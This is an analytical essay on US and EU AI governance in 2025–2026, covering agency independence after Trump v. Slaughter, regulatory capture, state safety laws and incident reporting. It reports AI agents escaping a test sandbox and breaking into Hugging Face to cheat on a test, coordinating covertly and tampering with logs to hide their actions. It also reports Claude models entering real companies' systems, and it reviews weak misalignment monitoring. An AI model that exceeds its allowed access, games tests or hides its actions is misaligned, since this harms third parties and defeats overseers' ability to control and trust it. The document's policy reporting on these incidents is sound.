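When Trump took office, the Federal Trade Commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. Lina Khan, the outgoing chairwoman, resigned as custom required, which left two of each. In March 2025 Trump fired the remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said they were out of step with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct.

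The Senate confirmed a third Republican in April, so Trump would have controlled the commission even without firing the Democratic commissioners. The dismissals mainly removed dissenters. An all-Republican commission could drop a case against an AI company without a Democratic commissioner publicly explaining why that was a mistake.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Trump has dismissed dozens of officials with similar legal protections, and members of at least eight agencies sued. The ABA Journal describes a broad campaign to replace perceived liberals with loyalists. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that he also fired Democrats at agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products, including toys.

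### Trump v. Slaughter

Slaughter won in the lower courts, which had to follow the 1935 decision that Roosevelt had unlawfully fired William Humphrey. The Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single president. No president can carry out every law alone, so officers have to use some of that power for him. The president must therefore be able to dismiss them, Roberts reasoned, or voters could not fairly hold him responsible for what they do. Roberts cited as support the debates of 1789, when the first Congress set up the first departments, and a 1926 ruling about a postmaster in Oregon.

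The 1935 decision had avoided this conclusion by describing the commission's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts replied that today's commission writes binding rules, decides cases against companies itself and sues for penalties in federal court. He considered all of this to be carrying out the law.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the dissenters, argued that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the old rule when they built the modern government. She listed agencies that may lose their independence, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, both of which matter for powering data centres.

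The ruling does not settle whether a president can fire lower-ranking officials directly, or what happens to civil service protections. Past agency decisions may also be in doubt. *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, a summary of the rulings by the law firm Paul, Weiss, predicts that companies will challenge old penalties and settlements by arguing that the agency's structure was unlawful.

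Roberts left room for one kind of independent body, an agency that helps Congress with its own work. He cited an earlier case that treated investigating and informing differently from suing. Congress could perhaps set up a commission, with members protected from dismissal, to investigate AI accidents and publish its findings. If the commission could also fine a developer or block a release, the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will.

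The Congressional Research Service lists other options for Congress. It could take powers back from the agencies, forbid them to act without a minimum number of members present, or require more than a simple majority for decisions. On a commission divided three to two, a four-vote rule would give the minority a veto. But rules that stop a commission from acting against the president's critics could also stop it from acting against a dishonest AI company, which would suit firms that want little regulation. Trump could veto any of these changes.

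### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, the Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, could stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over an allegation that she had made false statements on mortgage documents before she took office. The law allows a president to remove a governor only "for cause", and Roberts held that this required a serious reason connected with her fitness for the job. Trump also had to show her the evidence and let her answer it.

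Roberts distinguished the Federal Reserve by its history. Congress had chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 and kept them outside the president's control, because people would not trust a currency that politicians could manipulate. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" with the *Slaughter* ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* similarly says the Court's theory of presidential power would, by its own terms, seem to cover the Federal Reserve.

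The exception has not ended the pressure on Cook. In October Trump set up a committee to investigate her and ordered her to answer its questions on 5 November (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). The hearing is now due on 14 December (Talking Points Memo, *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*, 2026). Cook has declined to appear, and ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that her lawyers believe the committee has already made up its mind.

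An AI regulator would struggle to qualify for the same exception as the Federal Reserve. The founders had national banks but nothing like a software safety agency. The Fed also has powerful support from investors around the world, who worry about a central bank that takes orders from a politician. Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned that even brief uncertainty about the Fed's status could cause turmoil in the world economy. Investors seem unlikely to panic if a president fires an AI inspector.

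### What these agencies decide about AI

The Federal Trade Commission polices false claims about AI products, enforces rules on children's data and, together with the Justice Department, reviews mergers. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that the law on robocalls covers cloned voices. The Securities and Exchange Commission polices what AI companies tell investors, including in filings for share sales such as Anthropic's. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates interstate power transmission and wholesale power markets, so its rules affect how quickly data centres can connect to the grid and who pays for the new lines.

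The clearest reversal concerns Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing tool. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused it of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. The final order, issued that December, barred Rytr from selling a review-writing service. Both Republican commissioners had voted against the case because the tool had legitimate uses and they saw no proof that the reviews had deceived anyone. In December 2025 the commission, by then entirely Republican, cancelled the order, citing Trump's AI Action Plan.

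In June 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission also withdrew a 2023 proposal that would have required brokers and investment advisers to address conflicts of interest when they used AI and similar tools to steer their customers.

The Federal Trade Commission has become more tolerant of AI tools that other people might misuse, but it has still pursued false advertising and risks to children. In April 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, although the tool scored 53 per cent in a test. In September it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots as companions.

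### Has the industry captured its regulators?

The economist George Stigler published the best-known theory of regulatory capture in 1971. In his view, an industry gets favorable regulation from politicians in exchange for votes and money. The industry wants subsidies, protection from new competitors, limits on substitute products or help in fixing prices.

The public tends to lose because its costs are spread thinly. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $2 a year and gives the $200 million equally to five companies. Each company gains $40 million a year and can sensibly spend millions defending the rule, while no household would spend an afternoon fighting it to save $2.

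Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Farmers wanted heavy trucks, while railroads wanted limits on a competitor. States with more farm trucks allowed heavier loads, and so did states where railroads carried freight over long distances and faced less competition from trucks. These results fit the theory, but they don't show what anyone asked for or whether the limits were bad for the public.

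Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think scholars and journalists diagnose capture too easily. They want evidence that regulation repeatedly moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, that the industry intended this, and that it did something that could plausibly have caused it. Carpenter also asks anyone alleging capture to state what the public interest required, so that others can dispute it. He adds that capture can also weaken rules, whereas Stigler had emphasised rules that keep competitors out. Critics of AI policy usually allege this "corrosive" capture.

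The Rytr case does not meet their standard. The decision helped a company, but no public evidence suggests that Rytr or a larger AI firm asked for it, and the two Republicans had already objected before Trump won the election. The case is much better evidence of presidential control, since the commission itself cited the president's plan as a reason.

The dismissal of Shira Perlmutter looks more suspicious. Trump fired her as head of the Copyright Office in May 2025, a day after the office released a draft report concluding that some training of AI models on copyrighted work would be unlawful. The timing suggests a motive, but nobody has produced a request from an AI company to fire her, and the office's opinion did not bind the courts. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has left in place a lower court's order that keeps her in the job during her lawsuit.

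Chip export policy is the closest case to regulatory capture. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied Trump in person before the government dropped its ban on selling the H20 chip to China in July 2025. The change favoured Nvidia, which had plainly sought it. The remaining dispute is over whether the sales serve the public interest. The government also demanded a share of the revenue, which a captured regulator would not normally do.

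### David Sacks's investments

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and crypto in January 2025 and kept his ties to his investment firm, Craft Ventures. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the White House granted him two waivers. In November 2025 The New York Times counted 708 technology investments in his disclosures, at least 449 of them in AI-related companies that his policies might help.

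Sacks called the story a hoax. His spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules, sold the holdings that government ethics officials told him to sell, and lost money by taking the job. He had sold, or begun selling, stakes in several large technology companies. Many of the remaining companies were ordinary software businesses that had added AI to their products, as nearly every software business has, so the figure of 449 overstates how specific his personal stake in AI policy was.

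By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the investments alone do not prove capture. Someone would have to show that Sacks's advice changed a decision and that an official without investments would have advised differently. That is hard to show because J. D. Vance and other officials wanted similar policies, and Sacks had argued for light regulation before he joined the government.

But conflict-of-interest rules exist because motives are hard to prove. They let the public trust a decision without knowing the official's motives, and a waiver removes that assurance. Sacks also had influence over agencies that Congress meant to be independent. A December 2025 order on state AI laws directed the chairmen of the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission to consult him on work it assigned to them. In 2014, when Barack Obama wanted the communications commission to adopt rules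 on equal treatment of internet traffic, he argued for them publicly and said the decision was the commission's alone.

### A president's regulator or an industry's

The president and the industry often wanted the same thing in 2025, so it is easy to confuse presidential control of regulators with industry control. Amazon's experience helps to distinguish the two. Its donation to Trump's inauguration did not prevent a $2.5 billion judgment over Prime subscriptions, which the Federal Trade Commission obtained in September 2025, when it had no Democrats left. The case had begun under Khan.

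Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority in *Slaughter*, worried about what a president could do with several agencies at once. He wrote that a business out of favour might survive an investigation by the Federal Communications Commission, but perhaps not a Federal Trade Commission rule against its usual practices and a securities prosecution as well. As a recent example of pressure from a single agency, he cited the communications commission's chairman, who was annoyed by a late-night host's remarks in September 2025 and hinted at trouble for broadcasters that failed to act.

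AI firms are especially exposed to this kind of pressure because they need so much from government. A developer might want approval for a merger, a quick connection to the grid and a smooth share sale, all from agencies that now answer to the president. That gives it a strong reason to stay friendly with him, whatever its executives believe. It also makes business support for Trump harder to interpret. A company that donates out of fear will probably donate to the next president too, so its donations are weak evidence of the committed backing that a political order needs.

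### Who should a regulator answer to?

Supporters of the ruling make a serious democratic argument that voters choose a president and can replace the president's party, but never choose a trade commissioner. Humphrey himself was a Republican loyalist with ties to the lumber industry who wanted to keep his seat after voters had overwhelmingly elected a president with the opposite programme. Roberts also argued that agencies protected from the president become more dependent on Congress, and the Atomic Energy Commission's long subordination to a single congressional committee supports this claim. Presidential control may also help people who want stricter rules for AI, since a president elected on that promise in 2028 could replace reluctant commissioners on the first day.

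Sotomayor replies that an agency without protection can punish the president's enemies and reward allies. She also values stability, because companies and consumers plan around rules they expect to outlast an election.

The argument from accountability is also weaker for AI than for most subjects. A voter has to judge a president on everything from prices to wars with a single vote, and AI still ranked low among voters' priorities in the Blue Rose survey. Very few people will change their vote over a cancelled order against a company like Rytr, and many will never hear of it if there is no dissenting commissioner to object. A second-term president does not face the voters again.

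Regulatory independence has a mixed record. It let Brooksley Born publish her warning about derivatives, but it did not stop the Civil Aeronautics Board from shielding airlines from competition. Elected presidents should be able to set priorities, but the case for independence is stronger for individual investigations and the publication of evidence, where political favours do the most harm and are hardest for voters to see.

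### What a lasting AI-centred order would probably do

No AI-centred political order exists yet, so the following are forecasts. If one formed around rapid AI growth, with both parties competing for the industry's support, it would probably keep the agencies, because companies want someone to approve their mergers and connect their data centres. It would be more likely to change who works at the agencies and what they have time to investigate.

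| Protection | Probable effect | Sign to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Removal only for cause | It stays abolished, since each new president gains from the power | A Democratic president also fires commissioners over policy |
| Seats for the minority party | They stay empty, so fewer dissents reach the public | Vacancies last for years, even when the Senate would confirm someone |
| Budget | Agencies keep their money but spend less of it on AI enforcement | The White House budget office blocks money for a particular AI investigation |
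| Staff | More officials come from AI firms and expect to return | Ethics waivers become routine, and more staff lose civil service protection |
| Court review | It survives, because companies rely on it | Judges cancel old orders against AI firms because of *Slaughter* |

Large developers might also come to want stronger regulation, as Stigler's theory would predict. Sam Altman told senators in 2023 that he favoured a licensing agency for the most powerful models. A licence that costs $50 million in tests and paperwork would be a nuisance to OpenAI but would put a start-up out of business. If the biggest firms begin to support such rules while smaller ones oppose them, the rules may still make AI safer, but it would be worth asking Carpenter and Moss's questions again, starting with who drafted the exemptions.

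## 2025–2026: who checks the safety of advanced AI, and with what power

An American company can release an advanced AI model without any regulator's permission. A federal institute tests some models if their developers agree. Three states have passed laws requiring developers to report on safety, and the European Union can fine developers that sell there. Much of what the public knows about these models' failures comes from the companies themselves or from researchers they chose to give access to. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' computers during tests, and officials found that the law did little to require anyone to inform them.

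### The checks in December 2026

The federal institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute under Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Its staff test models for dangers to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but a developer that refuses to take part faces no penalty. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House decided not to release the framework publicly. Outsiders therefore can't check which dangers it covers or what happens when a model does badly.

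California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as risks that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Every three months they also send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from models they use internally, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

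Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). OpenAI took in that much about every 40 minutes in 2025, based on a leaked revenue figure. The public will learn little from the incident reports, because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law. From 2027, the state's emergency services office will publish an anonymized summary each year.

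New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates a small oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315.

The EU's AI Act is much stronger on paper. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce any "systemic" risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI in 2025, 3 per cent would have been about $390 million.

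An amendment that took effect in July 2026 weakened a different part of the EU law. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products until August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties on general-purpose models stayed in place.

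Outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do and how they misbehave, have no legal powers. They see whatever a developer agrees to show them. Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body, but it also depends on developers' cooperation.

| Check | What a developer must do | Who can compel it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing, unless it agrees to testing | Nobody | None |
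| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan, and report critical incidents within 15 days | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety plan, and report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
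| Outside evaluators | Only what it has agreed to | Nobody | None |

### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal broadband money, so states that kept regulating AI could lose funds. He and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten it to five years, with exceptions for child safety, but Blackburn soon withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove the ban. It would have blocked enforcement of state rules without adding federal safety rules to replace them, leaving a gap like the one after the *Wabash* ruling.

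Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so his December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband money. The order also called for a federal law to override state rules, except those on child safety.

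The best-known lawsuits have been about training data and discrimination, not catastrophic risk. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law that makes developers summarise their training data. In April 2026 it sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined that case on xAI's side.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft House bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that it would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. In exchange for the freeze, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the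 draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a much stronger draft. It would still override state AI laws, but it would also legally require developers to take reasonable precautions (a duty of care) and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Supporters of preemption, who had offered the states nothing fifteen months earlier, in 2025, were now offering a blocking power that no American regulator has.

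Anthropic wrote its own bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls it a variation on the FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts it is better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December, so the state laws stand. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

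### The case for one national rule

AI companies argue that a model is the same product in every state, so the strictest state decides for the whole country, including people who can't vote there. A start-up may not be able to afford lawyers who follow fifty legislatures. Some critics of the industry's politics agree that Washington should take the lead. Ro Khanna told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that he did not regret opposing an earlier California safety bill, because federal regulation would be better. Arnold and Llerena (2026) call for stricter rules in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, but they concede that states often lack the expertise to judge threats to national security.

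Differences between states' laws are a weaker argument against the laws on catastrophic risk than against state AI laws in general. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in identical words. A company with billions in revenue can meet a 15-day reporting deadline in one state and a 72-hour deadline in another. Companies probably have more trouble with the many state laws on hiring, chatbots and fake images, which differ much more.

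Under a single rule, any mistake also applies everywhere. If Congress had copied California's definition into federal law in early 2026 and overridden the states, a flaw in the definition that came to light that July would have applied nationwide.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

OpenAI had switched off its models' usual safeguards to test how well they could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

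Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July. If the agents had chosen a victim with weaker security, the public might not have heard about the breach.

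Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the period 7–13 July (beSpacific, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three researchers, writes under the same title that the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours and later tried to tamper with logs.

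But OpenAI had set conditions, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Mission Local reported that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it was still unclear what the company knew and when. No American safety agency can subpoena an AI developer's records and publish its own conclusions, as the National Transportation Safety Board can with an airline after a plane crash.

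After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and on 30 July reported three cases in which its Claude models had entered real companies' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for a review that METR had not yet begun, it found a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search had missed some transcripts. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

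In all four cases, an outside partner had built the test and mistakenly left it connected to the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August from its own testing of a Claude model that it had deliberately given internet access (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). The institute could publish what it saw without first persuading a company to let it investigate.

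### Why the law did not apply

At a hearing in Sacramento on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the OpenAI break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, at a minimum an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

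KQED reads this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion is narrower, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. They think the hardest part to satisfy is the increased risk of catastrophe, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. In July, when they wrote, they did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The investigators reported in late August that some had, which makes the case for deception stronger than it was when the state official testified.

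The larger problem is that a developer has to report an incident only if the model was deceptive and the danger has grown, but it may take an investigation to find out either. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of anything unexpected that changes what officials know about the risks, including from unreleased models. They would also let regulators adjust the definition of an incident and demand further details, because existing laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

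OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office about the break-in. This looks like a success for the European law, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* casts doubt on whether the law's reporting duty covers every incident of this kind.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill would have covered the incident. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Newsom had objected that it covered only the most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. Wiener was running for Congress when he made the claim. A yearly audit could easily have missed a software flaw that nobody knew about, but it would have been more likely to show whether anyone at OpenAI was watching the agents.

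### California goes to court

Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI and got few. A coalition of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general, also demanded answers (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Then, on 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company.

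In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. He wants a judge to order changes in how the company operates and make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to. That could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's $1 million per violation. But a lawsuit comes after the harm and can take years, and a judge would have to decide technical questions that a specialised agency might settle more easily.

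OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The complaint is fair, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, but it supports a general rule more than it supports leaving OpenAI alone. The suit could also lead other developers to disclose less. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose the most attract the most scrutiny.

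### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its own models. In its August 2026 report, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from very low to low. It also disclosed that for eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon had not run on some contractors' conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this failure as more serious than the change in the rating. Outsiders learned of the failure from Anthropic, four months after it ended.

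In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also had little confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

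Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a careful outside reader would have been too reassured. But they worked only from that document and could not search the company's records for problems it had left out.

Anthropic also had the right to veto their review or remove any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say that its comments led only to small changes. In September, METR (2026) had published a short assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could edit that assessment. METR was not paid. It had ten business days to test the model and relied heavily on a questionnaire, an interview and test scores that Anthropic supplied.

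Anthropic changed the terms in October. According to a report in Japanese by Kanehiro Akinai (2026), Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and gave up its veto over their risk analysis. It kept the right to remove confidential information. An early result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors.

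METR could at least disagree with Anthropic in public. Anthropic tracks how much its models speed up AI research, because fast progress could outpace its safety work, and it had set an early warning threshold for this speedup. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by July, but still considered the risk of catastrophe from those models low.

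With better access, METR's researchers probably understood the risks better than they had in September, but the public could check less of their reasoning and had to rely more on their reputation. METR also needs Anthropic's permission to come back, which gives it a reason to be tactful even if it takes no money. A law that guaranteed access would remove that reason, and officials could read the confidential evidence without giving it to competitors.

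### Few rules, or rules the largest firms can meet

If AI firms anchored a political order, the effect on safety would depend on which of them led it. The investors behind Leading the Future want few rules. Under their leadership, Congress would probably override state laws and put little in their place. Federal testing would stay voluntary, and the public would hear about a break-in only if the victim noticed it or the developer voluntarily disclosed it. Start-ups and developers of freely downloadable models would gain the most.

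Anthropic leads the firms that want rules they can meet. OpenAI has moved the same way since the break-in. Its leaders opposed SB 1047, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. An order led by these firms could bring audits, wider incident reporting and perhaps a federal power to block a model. It would also help a company that wants to be careful, because a competitor could no longer gain several months by skipping tests that the careful company runs.

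But the same rules could protect the largest firms. An expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's request might help prevent a catastrophe and also hinder its competitors. Audits and paperwork, like the licence that Sam Altman favoured in 2023, would cost a start-up a much larger share of its revenue than they would OpenAI.

SB 53 avoids much of this problem by placing its main duties on firms with over $500 million in revenue. But a new lab with billions from investors and nothing to sell could then train a very powerful model with few obligations. The FRONTIER Act would apply basic reporting duties to anyone who trains a model above a certain size, and reserve audits for developers that also earn and spend a lot. This is a better design because the danger depends on the model rather than its developer's sales.

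Large firms can also benefit from a rule that doesn't change what they do. SB 53 makes each developer follow its own safety plan, so a company can promise less and still say that it meets every legal requirement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers. Even with real licensing powers, nuclear regulators in the 1950s put the industry's growth ahead of unanswered safety questions.

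An order led by firms that accept rules would probably be safer than one led by firms that don't, even if some of those rules kept competitors out. The gain in safety would be much larger if an independent body set the standards and could publish failing results. The best evidence that this system was working would be a decision that cost one of its supporters money, such as delaying a model that Anthropic or OpenAI was ready to sell.

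### Agreed limits and antitrust law

Some politicians and executives want developers to slow down together. In September, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, asked the leading companies for an independently verified agreement to pace development until safety research catches up (Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement*).

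On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words, or pieces of words,

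perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. One that gave it a probability of one in two would score 2, so lower is better.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Developers also improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This can make the model much better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan warned that a limit on perplexity would push labs towards more of this training.

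Who gained from a limit would depend on how it worked. A fixed ceiling would hold back the leaders and let others catch up. If passing each limit required expensive safeguards that only a few companies could build, the leaders might keep their advantage longer. Either way, a lab that expected its competitors to cheat would have a strong reason to cheat first, as members of the railroad pools did.

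American antitrust law may also bar rival AI developers from agreeing to hold back their best products. It bans many agreements that restrict competition, even when the companies have good motives. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

In a lawsuit on 18 September, chatbot subscribers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of an illegal agreement, citing public statements by the companies' leaders in support of slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026)). Similar public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, and the companies' conduct doesn't suggest one either. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had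 called for a slowdown (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026)).

Even a weak antitrust case could make lawyers nervous about safety talks between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for such talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what was allowed. Congress could avoid much of the problem by setting the limits itself, because companies that obey a law don't need a private agreement with their competitors.

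## 2025–2026: how critics of AI firms and of government AI policy have been treated

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for two purposes. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The government was punishing a leading member of the AI coalition.

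Other critics have less money and fewer lawyers. They include employees who think their company takes too many risks, nonprofit groups and researchers, and residents and legislators who oppose a data centre or want stricter rules. The pressure on critics also varies. Someone who ignores a subpoena can end up in front of a judge. A cancelled contract or a super PAC's ads against a candidate can do a lot of damage without legally compelling anyone. An official who calls a safety group alarmist is engaging in ordinary argument, as the industry's critics also do.

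### Two limits on Claude

The dispute began with a contract that both the Biden and Trump administrations had accepted. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* that the Biden administration signed it in June 2024 and that Trump's Defense Department expanded it in July 2025 with basically the same restrictions. These included bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds, tracks and kills people without human involvement.

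Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what happened next. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

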